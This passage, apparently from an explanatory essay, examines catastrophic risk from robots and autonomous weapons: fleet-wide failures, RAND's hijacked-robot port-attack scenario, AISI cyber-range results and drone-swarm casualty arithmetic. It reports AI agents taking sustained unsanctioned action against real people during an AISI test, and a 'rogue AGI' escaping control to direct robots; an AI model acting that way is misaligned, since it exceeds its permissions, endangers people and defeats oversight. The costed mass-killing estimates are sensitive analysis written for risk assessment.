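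The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, attribute the crashes to several failures. Along with the fault itself, they blame Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight, which explain how the fault got into service and stayed there. Even so, the same simple program, far less capable than narrow AI, pushed the nose down in both crashes.

The comparison with robots has limits. Each crash killed more than 150 people because that many were on board, whereas most robots can hurt only one person at a time. The aircraft also crashed at different times, because MCAS became dangerous only when a sensor on that aircraft failed. The shared fault made disasters more frequent, but people had time to work out the cause and ground the fleet before more aircraft crashed. A bad update that acted on every machine at once would not give people time to intervene.

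### Fleets that failed together

Robotaxis and home robots have had several fleet-wide problems since late 2025. In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns.

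Many of the cars froze instead. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of city records, explains that a Waymo sends a request to a remote operator when its software can't resolve a situation, and that day the operators received more requests than they could handle. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to clear about 60 of the cars from the roads by hand. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up firefighters for several minutes on their way to the burning substation.

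Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city. About a tenth of the fleet may therefore have stopped.

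*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives a more specific cause. The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. Several cars behind could not avoid hitting them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The service was still suspended 100 days later.

Stopping is often safest for a single driverless car that can't determine how to proceed, but when 100 cars stop on a city's ring roads, they block traffic and cause collisions. A draft Chinese national standard would therefore require a driverless car to handle a lost connection safely without remote help.

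A shared fault can also make cars carry on when they should stop. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It paused motorway rides across the United States while it updated the software (SlashGear, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Being able to change every car's software lets a company spread a fault quickly but also repair one.

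One person can gain access to thousands of machines. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller and, with the help of an AI coding assistant, accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). The flaw allowed remote control and access to cameras and microphones, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI has since fixed the flaw and promised Azdoufal $30,000.

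The Romo flaw threatened people's privacy much more than their physical safety, because a robot vacuum is small, slow and close to the floor. The same flaw in a fleet of large humanoids or driverless lorries would be far more dangerous.

#### How many robots could fail together

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, puts the number of robots in use in the millions, counting driverless cars, drones and household and business robots. For common-cause failure, this total matters less than the number of robots that share a weakness. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo, and the Romo flaw affected about 7,000 vacuum cleaners.

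These fleets are much smaller than the million robots in the invented example. If a bad update made one Waymo in a thousand kill someone, four people would die. For more than fifty people to die, about one car in 78 would have to kill one person each before Waymo could stop the fleet. A mass-casualty robotaxi accident is therefore possible, but it would take an unusually lethal fault. The required fraction falls as fleets grow, to about one car in 20,000 for a fleet of a million.

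### RAND's robot catastrophe

Vermeer and colleagues are less worried about accidents than about someone taking over other people's robots. They compare this to an insider threat, because the robots would already be in homes, on roads and at workplaces when they attacked people. The paper leaves out weapons that a hostile country builds for its own use in war.

They set out what different attackers might do with AGI and hijacked robots at four levels of severity:

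| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalk or threaten leaders, officials and their families | A sustained campaign of violence | An insurgency by humans, AI and robots | General warfare by humans, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalk or threaten rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
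| Individuals | Stalk people, extort money | One or a few assaults | One mass-casualty event | No entry |

The table records expert judgements, and Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is or how many people would die. Their levels also differ from the ones used here. Several mass-casualty events count as catastrophic in their table, but would fall far short of a global catastrophe unless they killed millions. Only the general warfare in the top row seems capable of killing that many people.

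Vermeer and colleagues' main scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas storage around the ports, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. Vermeer and colleagues warn that blast, fire or hazardous chemicals would endanger the million or so people who live or work in the area. The attack would also disrupt a third of the country's container shipping and damage much of its oil refining. Repairs could be slow if robots had taken over the work and nobody trusted them any more.

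One million is the number of people exposed, not an estimate of deaths. As with a single robot carrying a bomb, most of the destructive energy would come from the explosives and stored fuel, not from the robots.

Harm can spread from one machine to many without superintelligence. Vermeer and colleagues assume only AGI, and their attacker might be a government or a "rogue AGI", an AGI that has escaped human control. They worry that a weakness shared by many robots could let such an attacker give malicious instructions, which the robots would carry out intelligently. They describe robots with good mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power as potentially "one software update or hack away" from this.

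Vermeer and colleagues worry that robots will greatly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect the public from them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because officials can act on many robots at once, just as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX as a model. A shared supplier is a more serious problem. Vermeer and colleagues argue that if Chinese companies came to dominate the American robot market, China could have many robots inside the United States that it might use for sabotage.

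#### Keeping robot controllers narrow

The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues proposes three layers of protection. Manufacturers should first design robots to be physically safe, then secure them against tampering and hacking, and governments should support both steps with laws and liability. The paper also recommends that robots have only the abilities their job requires, since a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

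One example policy would ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. These machines would use narrow AI made for navigation and their particular task. An AGI could help create that narrow AI, but could not build or install a robot controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. Another policy would allow software updates only while a robot is parked and physically connected to an authorised charging station.

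A narrow controller would limit what a hijacker could do with a robot. The hijacker could send a delivery robot with such a controller to the wrong address or perhaps drive it into someone, but could not tell it to find a particular person and improvise a weapon.

The ban would not prevent common-cause failures in general, since the 737 MAX crashes and the Wuhan stoppage did not involve AGI. Updates by cable would make hijacking harder and stop an update from going wrong while a robot was moving, but they would not prevent the disaster in the invented example, because a manufacturer could still send the same bad update to every charging station.

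Narrow controllers might make some accidents more likely. In the safety tests described earlier, a small model built for robots carried on despite danger far more often than the leading general models. A robot with limited understanding is harder to misuse for a complicated crime, but may also be less able to recognise that an instruction would hurt someone.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to agree it was worth the economic cost, that inspectors could not easily check so many robots, and that malicious builders would ignore it. There is also no agreed test for AGI. Meanwhile, developers are moving in the other direction. Google's Gemini Robotics 2, for example, puts a general reasoning model in charge of a robot's movements. Gemini is not an AGI by most definitions, but whoever drafted the ban would have to decide how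 close to AGI a controller could be.

### Which steps need general AI

RAND's scenario assumes an attacker with AGI, but most parts of the port attack do not obviously require it. Humans can choose targets and obtain explosives, and narrow AI can drive a vehicle or fly a drone to a set location. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger have imagined a computer virus that uses only narrow AI to take over ordinary machines and attack people with them. AGI would be most useful for taking control of many different robots and directing them as conditions changed.

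There is better evidence on AI's ability to attack computer networks than on its ability to direct robots. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was significantly better than earlier models at attacks with many steps.

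One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

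With only ten attempts, these rates are imprecise. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the gap between the two models. But even one success shows that a model can complete the whole attack. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a later comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

None of these models is a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether they are AGI. A skilled human can do the same work in 20 hours, so an attacker with enough experts would not need AI. AI would mainly let a small group attempt what now takes a large organisation, perhaps against many targets at once. This would help the individuals in the bottom row of RAND's table more than the states in the top row, which can already employ large teams of hackers.

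An AI system may also start an attack that nobody asked for. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The incident suggests that an AI well below superintelligence could start such an attack, though it is not evidence that an AI would try to hurt anyone physically.

The range results are weak evidence about real targets. The networks are small, and AISI gives the model initial access, so it does not have to break in. AISI acknowledges that the ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. A robot company with a competent security team would be a harder target, although the Romo case suggests that not every company is well defended.

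The results show even less about robots. Neither range tests whether a model can take over a fleet of robots or direct one through a crowded street, though Cooling Tower comes closer because it simulates equipment that controls physical processes. Even if a model broke into a manufacturer's network, the robots might accept only updates with a valid digital signature, or a separate safety controller might limit their speed and force. An attacker who overcame those protections would still have to keep the robots moving while their owners tried to switch them off.

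## Autonomous weapons and mass killing with narrow AI

Autonomous weapons are probably the best evidence that robots could kill many people without superintelligence, although what they have done so far is less dramatic than campaigners sometimes suggest. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody activates it. An attacker who owns an autonomous armed drone doesn't have to steer it or take control of it from someone else, as a hijacker would, and the drone is already built to carry out attacks.

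### The scalability argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that narrow AI is enough to build lethal autonomous weapons. Russell (2022) writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that such a weapon has to move, perceive its surroundings and make tactical decisions. By 2015, existing machines could do each of these things: groups of small drones flew through narrow windows, the software in driverless cars tracked pedestrians, and programs that played video games chose tactics. Russell's robotics colleagues thought that somebody could combine these skills within 18 months. In 2017, a Russian ambassador told him that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

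An autonomous weapon is easier to build than a driverless car in one respect, because it can be less reliable. Russell thinks armed forces would accept a weapon that worked 80% of the time, since they could send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A flaw in their shared software would raise that chance, as with the two emergency stops in the earlier example.

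An autonomous weapon does not need a motive. Russell compares it to a chess program, which finds its own moves once a person starts it, even in positions nobody has seen before. In the same way, a person can decide whom a weapon should attack and leave the rest to the software. Russell says Skynet, the malicious computer system in the Terminator films, has never been a real problem.

His main worry is that nobody has to supervise each weapon. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban, makes the same point in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021). An army that buys twice as many guns cannot do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers, but Jones argues that the harm from autonomous weapons depends solely on how many there are.

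Autonomy makes it easier to use many machines together and harder for anyone to stop them. In a hypothetical attack where each strike occupies a pilot for half an hour, 100 pilots could carry out at most 200 strikes an hour, however many drones they had. They would need 50 hours to use 10,000 drones, which would give the people under attack two days to hide, shoot back or find the pilots. If the drones were autonomous, all 10,000 could attack within the first hour, leaving people almost no time to respond.

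"Solely" is too strong, however, because an attacker without pilots still needs people to build, store, transport and launch the weapons. A lone attacker, unlike a government, usually doesn't have these people.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at FLI, has estimated what mass killing might cost. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he supposes that a factory could make small armed drones for $100 each, that half of them would fail, and that delivery would double the cost. This gives

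$100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 = $400 per death,

or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop and then tens to hundreds of millions per warhead.

These figures are assumptions. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an update from the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at about $1,000, which is close to Aguirre's figure. But his estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. If defences stopped 99 drones in 100, each death would cost $20,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $2 billion, which few attackers other than governments could pay.

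### The claim that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre classes some autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many people without an army or a similar organisation. Russell thinks a weapon obviously belongs in that category if someone can wipe out a million people by typing a command.

The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) notes that one study found 20 definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" within the US government. Some list particular weapons, such as nuclear and chemical ones, but give no basis for deciding whether a new weapon belongs on the list. Others count anything that kills enough people, which would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September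 2001. Kallenborn therefore asks why people treat these weapons differently from others, and finds three reasons: they do enormous harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they work by unusual means such as disease, poison or radiation.

Drone swarms fail the last test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. Kallenborn thinks they could pass the test of harm, since a large enough swarm would exceed any threshold, though he considers them less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. This part of his argument is weak on its own, because enough rifles would exceed any threshold too. The difference, as Russell and Aguirre point out, is that rifles need soldiers to fire them.

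Only some swarms fail to spare civilians. If people choose the targets, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. He therefore applies the label only to *armed, fully autonomous drone swarms*, whose drones move and select targets by themselves. Their software might not be able to tell a rifle from a rake in poor light. Even if it could, a person with a rifle may be a farmer, and a wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target.

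How long this will remain true is uncertain. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said in 2012 that machines might acquire a limited ability to discriminate, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Ronald Arkin, another roboticist, thinks machines might eventually discriminate better than people, partly because an expendable robot can wait longer before firing. Kallenborn doubts this, since robots are valuable too. If Arkin is right, better software could take a swarm out of Kallenborn's category without making it less able to kill.

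Kallenborn worries that swarms cannot distinguish lawful targets from other people. Russell worries that someone could program them to kill all the men in a city or all the members of an ethnic group. Both fears are reasonable, because software may be able to sort people by a visible feature and still be unable to judge whether a particular person is a lawful target.

Aguirre thinks it may be much easier to build an autonomous weapon that kills effectively than one that obeys the laws of war, and that obeying them might require AGI. If so, an attacker who did not care about the law could field a robot army with only narrow AI.

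### The *Slaughterbots* dispute

In November 2017 Russell showed diplomats at a UN meeting in Geneva a short film called *Slaughterbots*, which he had made with FLI's money. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills, and unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn.

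Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, was unimpressed. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of an article that he wrote for *IEEE Spectrum*, calls the film "very much science fiction". He agreed that the technology existed. As Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him, he objected to four assumptions:

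- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded FLI, published a reply in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long passages from it. Scharre later answered them, and several years of war have since produced evidence that neither side had at the time.

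#### Would governments build them?

The reply argued that production had already begun. The American Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, was in mass production, and its owner could use it against civilians as easily as against soldiers. It still needed a radio link and was not fully autonomous. But the reply predicted that governments would order far more once one operator could launch thousands.

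Governments ordered far more drones without waiting for full autonomy. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. That figure covers many kinds of drones and comes from a government at war, so it is only a rough guide. The US military has also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Founders Pledge.

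Scharre doubted that governments would build drones as weapons of mass destruction, and no government is known to have done so. They build them mainly to fight other armies. This is less reassuring than it was in 2017, because a country with a million armed drones could use them for mass killing without building anything new.

#### Would defences work?

The film claimed that people would be helpless, which Scharre called a "farce". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to develop a defence, they wrote, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective.

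The Blitz supports Scharre's argument more than they allowed. It killed a little over 40,000 civilians, about one per bomber sortie, although each bomber carried far more explosive than a small drone can. Many bombs missed, and people went to shelters or left the cities. A reader's response to Aguirre, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, makes the same point about drones. Small drones soon run out of energy, so people who stayed indoors might have to wait only a few minutes, and a population that expected attacks would prepare for them.

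The war in Ukraine suggests that defences against drones work for a while and then need replacing. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but some pilots now steer their drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Russia sends large numbers of cheap drones every night to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops drones, calls defending against drones a hard research problem. Scharre was right that people would not be helpless, but nobody has found a cheap defence that protects a whole city.

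#### Could terrorists get them?

Scharre conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. But he thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from them, and he doubted that they could mount an attack on the scale of the film. According to the reply, the Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, which would probably have bought millions of small drones if they had been on the black market. Such a group could never assemble thousands of tanks or aircraft, so autonomous weapons would help it more than they would help a state.

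So far the record supports Scharre. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month, but these were not autonomous swarms. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. Kallenborn could not confirm a rebel group's claim to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. As of 2020, he knew of no non-state group that had developed a true swarm, in which the drones communicate and adjust to one another. He expected that step to be especially hard for such groups.

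Founders Pledge had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus about whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, a question that resolved "no" in January 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus now put the chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035 at 75%. This is a forecast, not evidence, but it does not depend on anyone building a superintelligence.

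### How much today's weapons decide

A drone is an autonomous weapon, as Russell and the UN use the term, only if it searches for a target, selects it and attacks without anyone approving the choice. People often call any armed drone a killer robot, but a person may steer the drone all the way to its target, or choose the target and let the drone guide itself over the last stretch.

Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines in Ukraine, that people remotely controlled most of them, and that the drones did not really cooperate with one another. Humans were also in control for some of the most striking successes, such as when a Ukrainian speedboat shot down two Russian Su-30 warplanes in May 2025.

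The main form of autonomy in use is automatic guidance during the final part of an attack. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a forum post, describes small drones that people fly by radio or cable until an AI targeting system takes over near the end, so the drone can hit its target even if it loses contact with the pilot. This makes each pilot more effective, but every attack still needs a pilot to choose the target and fly the drone towards it, so the number of pilots still limits the number of attacks.

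According to the same post, armies keep the pilots because software is still not reliable enough at telling enemy soldiers from friendly ones when the enemy uses camouflage and decoys. This is a serious problem for an army but a much smaller one for an attacker who does not care whom the drones kill. The absence of autonomous swarms in Ukraine is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could use them against civilians.

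There is less evidence that weapons now choose their own targets. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in select cases but not widely deployed. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. It also calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields", which is hard to reconcile with Scharre's account unless the term includes piloted drones.

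American policy leaves room for more autonomy. Scharre says senior US officers want to keep humans "in the loop", approving each attack, but that this is not official policy. He expects competition to remove people from at least some decisions, because a side that waits for human approval will react more slowly. He thinks the shift to large cooperating swarms will probably take decades.

AI can also increase the killing without choosing targets by itself. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports, citing *The Guardian*, that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. The software helps people find targets, which ordinary aircraft and missiles may then strike. These strikes are not evidence about robots, but they do show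 that narrow AI can remove a human bottleneck other than the pilot, the analysts who used to search for targets.

#### The Libyan case

Campaigners often cite an attack in Libya in March 2020 as the first by an autonomous weapon. Russell writes that, according to a 2021 UN report, Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. He treats this account as settled, and adds that the danger lay in deliberate attacks on fleeing soldiers rather than in mistakes about civilians.

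The words he quotes do not prove that the drone attacked autonomously, because a drone can hunt down and remotely engage someone with a pilot at the controls, and the Kargu's ability to attack by itself does not show that anyone used it. *UN talks on killer robots fail* (2021), from the Russian state outlet RT, notes that the UN account did not say whether the attack caused any casualties. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in December 2021, months after the UN report, that experts assumed people still made the final decision to attack on the battlefield. EVZ's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont. Omenirea, în fața unui risc imens* reported at the same time that most experts considered truly autonomous battlefield systems theoretical. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but the public evidence does not establish that one took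 place or that it killed anyone.

### When automatic weapons kill by mistake

There is firmer evidence that weapons that fire automatically can kill the wrong people. Countries have had air defences that can do this since at least the 1980s, because people may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American system of this kind, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard them. It had misclassified the Tornado as a missile. Patriot had human operators, but they had little time to question the information it gave them.

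The software was much simpler than today's AI. Scharre adds that armed forces have rarely used the automatic modes of such systems in war, so two fatal errors came from fairly little use. But three deaths are far from a mass-casualty event. A Patriot battery fires a few expensive missiles at a time and stays in one area, and its crew can switch it off.

Each of these limits is weaker for a swarm. Kallenborn gives the example of South Korea's automatic gun turret on the border with North Korea, where almost anyone who approaches is likely to be hostile. The turret is fixed in place, but if it had wheels, it could follow a target into a town or drive there by mistake.

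Scharre compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a faulty machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. A gunner can stop a runaway gun by breaking the ammunition belt (Common Dreams, 2021), but an autonomous weapon far behind enemy lines has nobody beside it to stop it. Scharre warns in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) that such a weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that a whole fleet might do the same.

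Drones that share a targeting program also share its flaws, so one flaw can cause a common-cause failure across all of them. Suppose the program mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a soldier. A human soldier with the same error rate who checked fifty civilians a day would make a mistake about every three weeks. Ten thousand drones that each checked fifty civilians a day would make about 500 mistakes on the first day. These figures are invented, and a careful army would test the program and keep the drones away from towns. But in this example, a narrow program with an apparently low error rate causes a mass-casualty event in a day without anyone intending it. Autonomous weapons might also react to each other too quickly for people to prevent a wider war.

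### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

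A group of government experts spent three years working under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal negotiations.

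The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without doing so. Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes slightly further than the old mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the instrument may not be legally binding, and any member can still block it.

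About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some other countries' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states were willing to consider a new protocol. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the mandate a "concrete result" that would help countries decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down".

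Russell has described a compromise that would address the scalability argument. In talks at Tegmark's house in 2019, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons considered banning only the small ones that target people. This would rule out cheap swarms but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell would accept such a ban but prefers a total one, because manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons and a black market would probably develop.

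Countries that want binding rules could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and later for cluster munitions. No single government could block it, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

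## Whether robot weapons could threaten humanity as a whole

A swarm that killed 100,000 people would be among the worst attacks in history, but more than 99.99% of humanity would survive it. Whether robot weapons could kill far more people depends partly on how many machines an attacker would need and whether anyone could make and deliver that many. Robots could also contribute to a larger disaster without doing most of the killing, by helping to start a nuclear war or helping a few people seize and keep power.

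### How many drones it would take

In 2018 Alexey Turchin asked whether slaughterbots could wipe out humanity. According to Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, he thought that swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under four conditions:

- more advanced technologies, such as AGI, arrive late;
- drones become extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each;
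- defences against drones lag behind;
- armed forces around the world accept swarms as a strategic weapon of attack.

Even then, Turchin doubted that swarms alone would threaten human survival, though he thought they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a very large war. His first condition means that the danger depends partly on AI progressing slowly, because a much more capable AI, if it arrived first, would probably change the world more than any swarm could, for better or worse. That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2018, because general-purpose models have improved quickly while people still pilot most armed drones.

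Simple arithmetic shows why the price matters. If each drone can kill at most one person, then

drones needed = population ÷ (share delivered × share working × share that gets past defences).

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If half of an attacker's drones reach the right area, 80% of those work, and a quarter of the working ones get past defences, then one drone in ten kills someone (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1). The attacker would need 82 billion drones to kill everyone. These shares are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them for an attack on this scale.

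At $100 each, the price Aguirre assumed, 82 billion drones would cost $8.2 trillion, not counting delivery. That is about three times the $2.7 trillion that the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At $1 each, the drones would cost $82 billion, which a large military power could afford. But if defences stopped 99 drones in 100 instead of three in four, the attacker would need about two trillion drones, which would cost about $2 trillion even at $1 each.

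The formula also overstates what the attacker could achieve, because it assumes that no drone targets a person whom another drone has already killed. If the attacker sent ten drones after each person, and each drone had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, about 35% of people (0.9¹⁰), or nearly 2.9 billion, would survive. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, the attacker would need about 217 drones per person, or 1.8 trillion in all.

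Drones that shared data on who was still alive would waste fewer attacks, but they would have to communicate across the whole planet. People's chances of being killed would also not be equal or independent. A person at an Antarctic research station is much harder to reach than a person in a city, and an attack that left the station's staff alive would not cause extinction.

Delivery may be harder than production. If each drone weighed 250 grams, like a small consumer model, 82 billion would weigh about 20 million tonnes, or roughly 100 full loads for the largest container ships. The attacker would then have to move them within a short flight of nearly everyone on Earth before any government noticed and responded. A superintelligent attacker would face the same logistical problem, although it might find ways to reduce its scale.

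### A global catastrophe needs far fewer

A global catastrophe would take far fewer drones than killing everyone. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, if they occur across several regions and within a few years. With the same invented shares, a million deaths would take ten million drones. Ten million deaths, which clearly meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, would take 100 million.

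Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones in the next decade or so. They cited a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following ten years. The civilian market was larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million by 2030.

The military estimate has proved too low. Putin claimed that Russia produced 1.5 million drones in one year, and even a tenth of that is more than the estimate allowed for the whole world in ten years. Limited production is therefore less of an obstacle to robot weapons killing a million people than it seemed in 2023. However, most of those drones need pilots, and Russia uses up the drones at the front instead of storing them for a sudden attack on several regions.

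Maas and colleagues thought their argument might not last. They noted that a country preparing to fight a rival of similar strength might expand production quickly, and that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. They also considered larger drones that could each kill many people. An attacker would need fewer of these but more explosives, so explosives rather than drones would be in short supply.

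Terrorists would find it hard to assemble such a force without anyone noticing. Governments could hide it more easily, but the ones most able to build it often have nuclear weapons already. Maas and colleagues collected estimates that a Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. That is close to Aguirre's figure of $40 million for a swarm attack that kills 100,000 people, and a single modern nuclear weapon could kill several times as many.

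They conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn thinks a swarm could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not the largest hydrogen bombs. A nuclear power might therefore add swarms to its arsenal without gaining much ability to kill on a global scale.

This reasoning is less reassuring when a government wants to kill people under its own rule. It would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons on its own territory, it would not have to send drones across an ocean, and its victims would have no air defences. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as possible exceptions that need more research. People have killed millions in such campaigns without robots, so the government would not need a superintelligence. It is still unclear how much easier autonomous weapons would make the killing.

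### A swarm that fits in a hangar

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse claim that a large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person alive, so somebody might build the whole force quickly and in secret.

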